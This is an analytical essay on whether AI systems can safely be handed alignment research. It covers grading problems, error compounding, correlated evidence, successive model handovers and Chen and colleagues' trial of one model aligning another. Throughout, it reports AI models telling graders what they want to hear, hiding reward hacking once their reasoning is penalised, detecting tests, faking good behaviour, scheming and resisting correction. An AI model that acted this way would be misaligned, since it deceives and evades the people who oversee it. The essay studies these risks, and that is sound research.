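Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, doubts that people can train an assistant to do work they can't judge. In the online discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, a 2025 essay by Joshua Clymer, he imagined a foundation that believes, for bad reasons, that human-level AI is decades away. It holds essay contests to find its mistakes, but its judges always give the prize to someone who reassures them. An assistant trained on those verdicts would learn to write reassuring essays. He accepted that people can train an assistant to produce solutions they can recognise, but where they can't recognise a solution, he expected the assistant to find and exploit the flaws in their judgement.

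Clymer replied in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He called the objection, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth had also raised, "garbage-in, garbage-out". He proposed rewarding assistants for how they reason rather than what they conclude. Graders would check whether an assistant updates its views sensibly on new evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they had no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. A foundation that was wrong about AI might still recognise good reasoning about student loans. An assistant that learned to reason well on such questions could then reach conclusions about AI that its graders didn't already hold.

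Critics replied that people may be no better at judging reasoning than at judging conclusions. One warned that the result would still be "slop", meaning subtly wrong work that is hard to tell from good work without time and expertise. For example, an assistant might learn to list three uncertainties in every answer because graders like them, but leave out the one that would change the conclusion. Clymer answered that the assistant only has to reason better than the people who would otherwise do the work. This is a fair standard, but developers need more than graders' impressions to know whether an assistant meets it.

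His best suggestion is to keep everything after a certain date, such as 2020, out of the training data and test whether the assistant can forecast later events or rediscover later research. An event either happened or didn't, so graders' opinions can't affect a forecast's score. The test is weaker for alignment research, because experts still disagree about which work since 2020 is good. One commenter pointed out that an assistant can tell original research from questions people already know how to grade, unless developers withhold so much knowledge that the assistant becomes less useful.

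An assistant may also know the answer without reporting it. Clymer describes one that works out whether abolishing the minimum wage would be a good idea but tells politicians what they want to hear. He says his proposal fails for a model that really aims at human approval. This limitation is serious because a late version of o3 strongly followed whatever it believed its grader wanted.

For important decisions, Clymer proposes that developers consult a "parliament" of advisers trained in slightly different ways. But the advisers might not be very independent. If their errors were as correlated as those of the three leading models that judged pairs of answers (a correlation of 0.56), nine advisers would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

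### Serious errors without a saboteur

Bowkis and colleagues ask whether automated alignment research could produce a disastrously wrong conclusion even without sabotage. In their account, a developer needs an overall safety assessment before releasing the next model. The assessment must show a low risk and be calibrated, so that a stated risk of 1% really is about 1%. Producing one requires at least two judgements that people tend to make badly: how much a substitute measure, such as an honesty test, reveals about conduct that nobody can safely observe, and how to combine many findings that could all be wrong for the same reason.

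This premise is hard to dispute, and Chen and colleagues accept much of it. They argue that their experiment is comparatively safe to automate because they use a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, to test whether each fix works. That is true of each fix, but a person still has to judge what better scores on ten known failures imply about a much more capable model.

Training a model on people's verdicts passes on their mistakes, and the same people are unlikely to notice those mistakes when they review the model's work. Human science has this problem too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether, and they abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics could recover because people kept testing ideas and replacing the bad ones, but a developer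 who wrongly declares a dangerous model safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

Mistakes about today's models have mostly been recoverable. Bowkis and colleagues agree that the risk is low with models weaker than people, because the misbehaviour of such models is often easy to catch. Their argument requires only that some future model will be the first whose failure nobody could undo. Developers may not know which model that is until they have released it.

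Bowkis and colleagues then give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Assistants make mistakes that people wouldn't make, so reviewers don't look for them. For instance, a model can recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for a person, and so might detect a test that looks realistic to its reviewer.
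- Copies of the same model share weights and training data, so their mistakes are more alike than those of different people.
- Assistants can produce far more research, which gives reviewers less time for each piece and creates more links between findings.
- A solution for very capable models might depend on an argument that no person can follow.

Training an assistant on approval can reduce its total errors much more than it reduces the errors that remain after review. Suppose human researchers make 100 errors in a body of work, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so 26 remain. Suppose also that an untrained assistant would make as many errors of each kind, and that training eliminates 90% of its obvious errors and none of its subtle ones. The trained assistant makes only 28 errors in the same amount of work, but about 19 remain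 after review.

The assistant's research is better than the human research, but reviewers now catch only a third of the errors, about nine, instead of three quarters. If the team assumes its old catch rate, it will estimate that three remain, when 19 do. The assistant's research would contain more errors than the human research only if the assistant made more than 28 subtle errors. Bowkis and colleagues say only that this could happen. Their claim that the errors will be harder to detect has much better support, and that difficulty is enough to make a safety assessment overconfident.

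There seems to be no direct published reply to the paper, but Leike had already answered part of it in *Alignment is not solved*. He argued that people will be able to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher because alignment research is their own field, and that if people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, so could such a system. This answers the worry about incomprehensible arguments well, at least for the first automated researchers. It doesn't deal with errors that people can read without noticing, as happened when physicists who believed in the aether understood each other's papers but missed the mistake.

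### Two incomplete remedies

If people can't reliably grade a task, developers can train an assistant on an easier task and hope that its skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of developers who want an assistant to design an experiment that shows whether a model is honest, but train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks look similar, and practice at predicting might teach the assistant a lot about what makes models lie. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the assistant will have learned to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether the skill carried over, developers would have to grade the experiment the assistant designed, which they can't do reliably.

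Some people expect training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to improve models' judgement in general, and cite how well models already write as evidence. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can tell good writing from bad, so models probably learned to write from reliable feedback on similar tasks. Their reply weakens the example but doesn't show that broad training won't work, and nobody has a theory that predicts when a skill will carry over to other tasks.

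The other remedy is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, a person might only have to decide the one claim that the whole disagreement depends on. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement. This approach helps if each of them is easier than the original, but we don't yet know whether that is true for alignment research. The answers also have to be combined, which is simple when each is a step in a proof, but much harder when each is a probability and they all depend on some of the same assumptions.

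Despite these problems, Bowkis's co-author Geoffrey Irving hasn't given up on automation. He is a founder of Resolution, a research organisation that brings together people from AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus. Resolution is betting that theory can show which automated research is worth pursuing, on the view that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Proofs would put some conceptual work into a form that people or computers can check. But a proof that a training method produces honest models is only as good as its definition of honesty and its assumptions about training.

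Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes funding for this work, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution says it will use the money either to make progress towards greater confidence in alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Combining evidence can go badly wrong even if every finding is reported honestly. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% suspicion that a new model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Assistants then write ten papers, each with a reassuring result that is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds:

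remaining odds = 0.25 × (½)^10 ≈ 0.00024

The remaining suspicion is about 0.02%, or one in 4,000. But now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption, such as a particular theory of how models come to behave as they do. There is a 10% chance that the theory is false, in which case a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as an honest one. The probability of seeing all ten results from a scheming model is then:

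0.9 × (½)^10 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

Multiplying the starting odds by 0.101 leaves a suspicion of about 2.5%, a hundred times the earlier figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the theory is false, so more papers of the same kind would barely reduce it. Five papers would have reduced the suspicion to 3.1%, and ten thousand would leave it at 2.4%.

| Evidence | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|
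| Ten independent papers | 0.02% |
| Ten papers with one shared assumption, 10% likely to be false | 2.5% |
| Two sets of five papers, each set with its own assumption, 10% likely to be false | 0.4% |
| Ten papers with one shared assumption, 1% likely to be false | 0.3% |

A developer therefore gains much more from testing the shared assumption, or from using an unrelated method for half the papers, than from commissioning more papers. For the same reason, an AI workforce that produces papers easily may add less confidence than its output suggests. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* argued that human science is trustworthy largely because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that a field run by one model or a few similar ones would lose that protection.

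The calculation is simple because the shared assumption and its probability are given. In practice, the developer may not know that the papers share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that the links between papers can change suddenly. For example, a set of papers might all depend on the assumption that a model can't interfere with its own training, and they would all fail together once a model learned to do so.

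One proposal is to borrow a method from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Another is to have an assistant condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read properly. Developers would then test whether another assistant could predict the original findings from the new studies alone. This would show whether the new studies had kept the information, but if the original papers shared a false assumption, an accurate condensation would repeat it.

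### Passing trust from model to model

An automated research programme would repeat this assessment for every new model. One model helps to establish that the next is safe, and that one helps with its own successor. If each of ten handovers has a 95% chance of being sound, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

To be 95% confident in the whole chain, developers would need about 99.5% confidence in each handover. Treating the handovers as independent may be too pessimistic, since a method that has worked nine times will probably work again on a similar model. But the models won't stay similar, because each one is more capable than the last.

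In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Clymer defended the chain by arguing that its steps can be small. He imagined an AI system that faithfully imitates a top researcher working for three months. Copies of it create and check a version that can do six months of work, which creates one that can do a year, and so on. Eight doublings would turn three months into 64 years. Each system only has to judge one slightly more capable than itself, and the main danger is that the new one is faking good behaviour.

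One critic objected that many researchers working for three months can't always replace one who works for six, because one person has to work through some problems in sequence. Clymer conceded that the scheme was "very suboptimal" and said he had used it only to show how trust might survive several handovers. Another critic compared the scheme to having people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer accepted the comparison, except that each group would create the next rather than control it. This concession matters because the people at the start couldn't stop the last system from doing harm, so they would have to be right to trust it.

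Small steps make each handover easier, as results from oversight games suggest, but more steps also give more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose one large jump in capability would fail 40% of the time because of its size, and this part of the risk falls with the square of the number of steps. Suppose every handover also carries a 1% risk that doesn't depend on its size, such as a faulty evaluation script.

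| Number of steps | Risk at each step | Risk that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 11% | 21% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 13% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 20% |

With these invented figures, the total risk is lowest at six or seven steps, where it is still about 12%. To lower it further, developers would have to reduce the fixed risk or improve the oversight.

Clymer argues that good models would look for errors that might otherwise compound. A varied group of systems could watch each other for signs of change and repair whatever they found. If each handover had a 50% chance of repairing a model that had gone wrong, the chance that the tenth model was sound would rise from 60% to about 91%. There would still be a 40% chance that at least one of the ten had been unsound, so repair helps only if an unsound model does no irreversible damage before it is repaired and doesn't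 resist correction.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) calls the hopeful version of this process a "Basin of Good Deference". A model that is aligned, wise and competent enough would make its successors more so, and trusting them would become safer with each generation, so the first model wouldn't have to be perfect. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. It recommends deferring to models only slightly more capable than the job requires, partly because weaker models are less likely to scheme.

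The chance that a series of handovers all turn out sound depends heavily on whether such a basin exists. If the first handover has a 10% risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the chance that ten in a row are sound is about 81%. If the first has a 1% risk but the risk grows by 50% each time, the chance is about 27%. A successful first handover is therefore weak evidence that the whole series will be sound, unless developers also know whether the risk is rising or falling.

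Bootstrapping could easily go wrong. In an example from Transformer, an instruction to check work carefully gradually becomes an instruction to make work look carefully checked. An assistant that had changed this way would approve a successor with the same fault, and each generation's favourable report would seem to confirm the previous one.

Developers might also notice deceptive reasoning in a new model and try to train it away, but teach the model to hide it instead. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which this happened with reward hacking. Training against the bad intentions that a model wrote in its reasoning made them disappear from the text, but the cheating continued. Clymer suggests keeping one detection tool out of training and using it to check whether training against another worked. This is sensible, but it gradually uses up independent tools, because each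 time developers choose a model for passing the reserved tool's test, passing becomes slightly weaker evidence that the training worked.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported an early trial of one such handover. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The two scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The early version had received some initial training on alignment-related examples but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

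Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods. It worked on all ten failures from the main experiment at once, because fixing one can make another worse. The scores came from Petri's simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model more aware of being tested or made it refuse harmless requests more often.

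Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Two published training programmes for open models, Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat, used roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million human or AI preference comparisons.

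The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 5 did nearly as well as Anthropic's alignment staff. Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to raise this one score, while Anthropic's training must address many problems outside the ten. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 noisy results, so it is probably somewhat too high. Petri can miss flaws that its scenarios don't provoke, as the tests on models with hidden behaviours showed. As in the main experiment, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive further training.

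The trial is better evidence for extending trust to the next model than for extending it to uncheckable work. It shows that a weaker model can improve a somewhat stronger one when it gets a score for each attempt. But Sonnet 5 didn't have to decide what the audit should look for or whether 65% was good enough. In a complete handover, an assistant would help with both decisions, and nobody could grade its answers by running Petri again.

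Chen and colleagues suggest a way to study part of that missing judgement. Developers could use earlier generations of models to train a forecaster that predicts, from what people knew about one generation, which new failures appeared in the next. The failures recorded in the later generation would serve as the correct answers. A good forecaster could help developers decide what to test before a failure has a benchmark. But it would learn mainly from failures that somebody eventually noticed, so it might be poor at predicting the ones that stay hidden.

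### Optimists and opponents of the plan

Leike's optimism rests largely on what happened in 2025. Early that year he was worried enough about deceptive and cheating models to write an internal memo. By November, Anthropic's new models were rated much more aligned in its automated audits than those released in May. Some fixes were surprisingly simple. *Alignment is not solved* reports that a modest mix of training examples and prompts nearly eliminated one kind of misconduct, which Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. Leike expects progress towards an automated researcher to be gradual, so that developers can adjust their safeguards along the way. An automated researcher with poor research taste could compensate by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results.

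This record is evidence that developers can correct faults they can measure, but it is weaker evidence about other faults, such as the one behind Claude Mythos 5's later attack on a real software project. Leike himself says that alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what models produce. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher quoted by Transformer, goes further, saying that good behaviour in limited assistant roles is very little evidence about more capable models working independently.

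Some opponents reject any plan to hand alignment over to AI, without claiming to know exactly where it would fail. They argue that companies with such a plan are admitting that they don't expect to solve alignment themselves. In the opponents' view, the companies don't know how hard the problem is, they intend to solve it with a method nobody has used, and a failure could kill everyone. The opponents add that people usually underestimate unfamiliar problems and overestimate untried methods. They would rather have a worldwide halt until developers can show that their AI systems are safe.

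This argument is no basis for estimating how likely the plan is to fail, and a similar one would have counted against many inventions that worked. But few inventions could do so much damage the first time they failed, and it is reasonable to expect the people taking such a risk to prove their case. The opponents are also right that "we don't know of a fatal flaw" is a poor safety argument for an untested method.

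Many supporters don't think the plan is safe in any ordinary sense. Redwood Research estimates that AI systems given a good start would have a perhaps better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small lead over competitors, but says that handing over in a rush "poses huge risks" and that more time would be much better. Carlsmith wants developers to try extremely hard to automate alignment research, partly because he doubts that the world will agree to a long pause. He too considers restraint in building more capable systems extremely important. The dispute is therefore partly about politics, since someone who expects competitors to go ahead regardless may accept a risk that would be indefensible if everyone could stop.

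The opponents reply that companies could make an agreement more likely by saying publicly how dangerous they think the plan is. A company that presents the plan as reasonable makes a halt seem less necessary, and then cites the lack of a halt as its reason for going ahead.

The technical part of the dispute is easier to settle with evidence. Researchers could make a task harder in stages and forecast before each stage how well an assistant's work will hold up. Forecasts that stay accurate as the jumps in difficulty get larger would support Leike's confidence in gradual progress, while unpredicted failures by assistants that do well on easy tasks would support his opponents' general suspicion.

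Bowkis and colleagues propose another useful experiment, in which one team uses an assistant to hide errors in a large collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The experiment would be most informative if the second team also had to write an overall safety assessment from the papers and state its confidence. Researchers could then compare that confidence with the errors the team missed.
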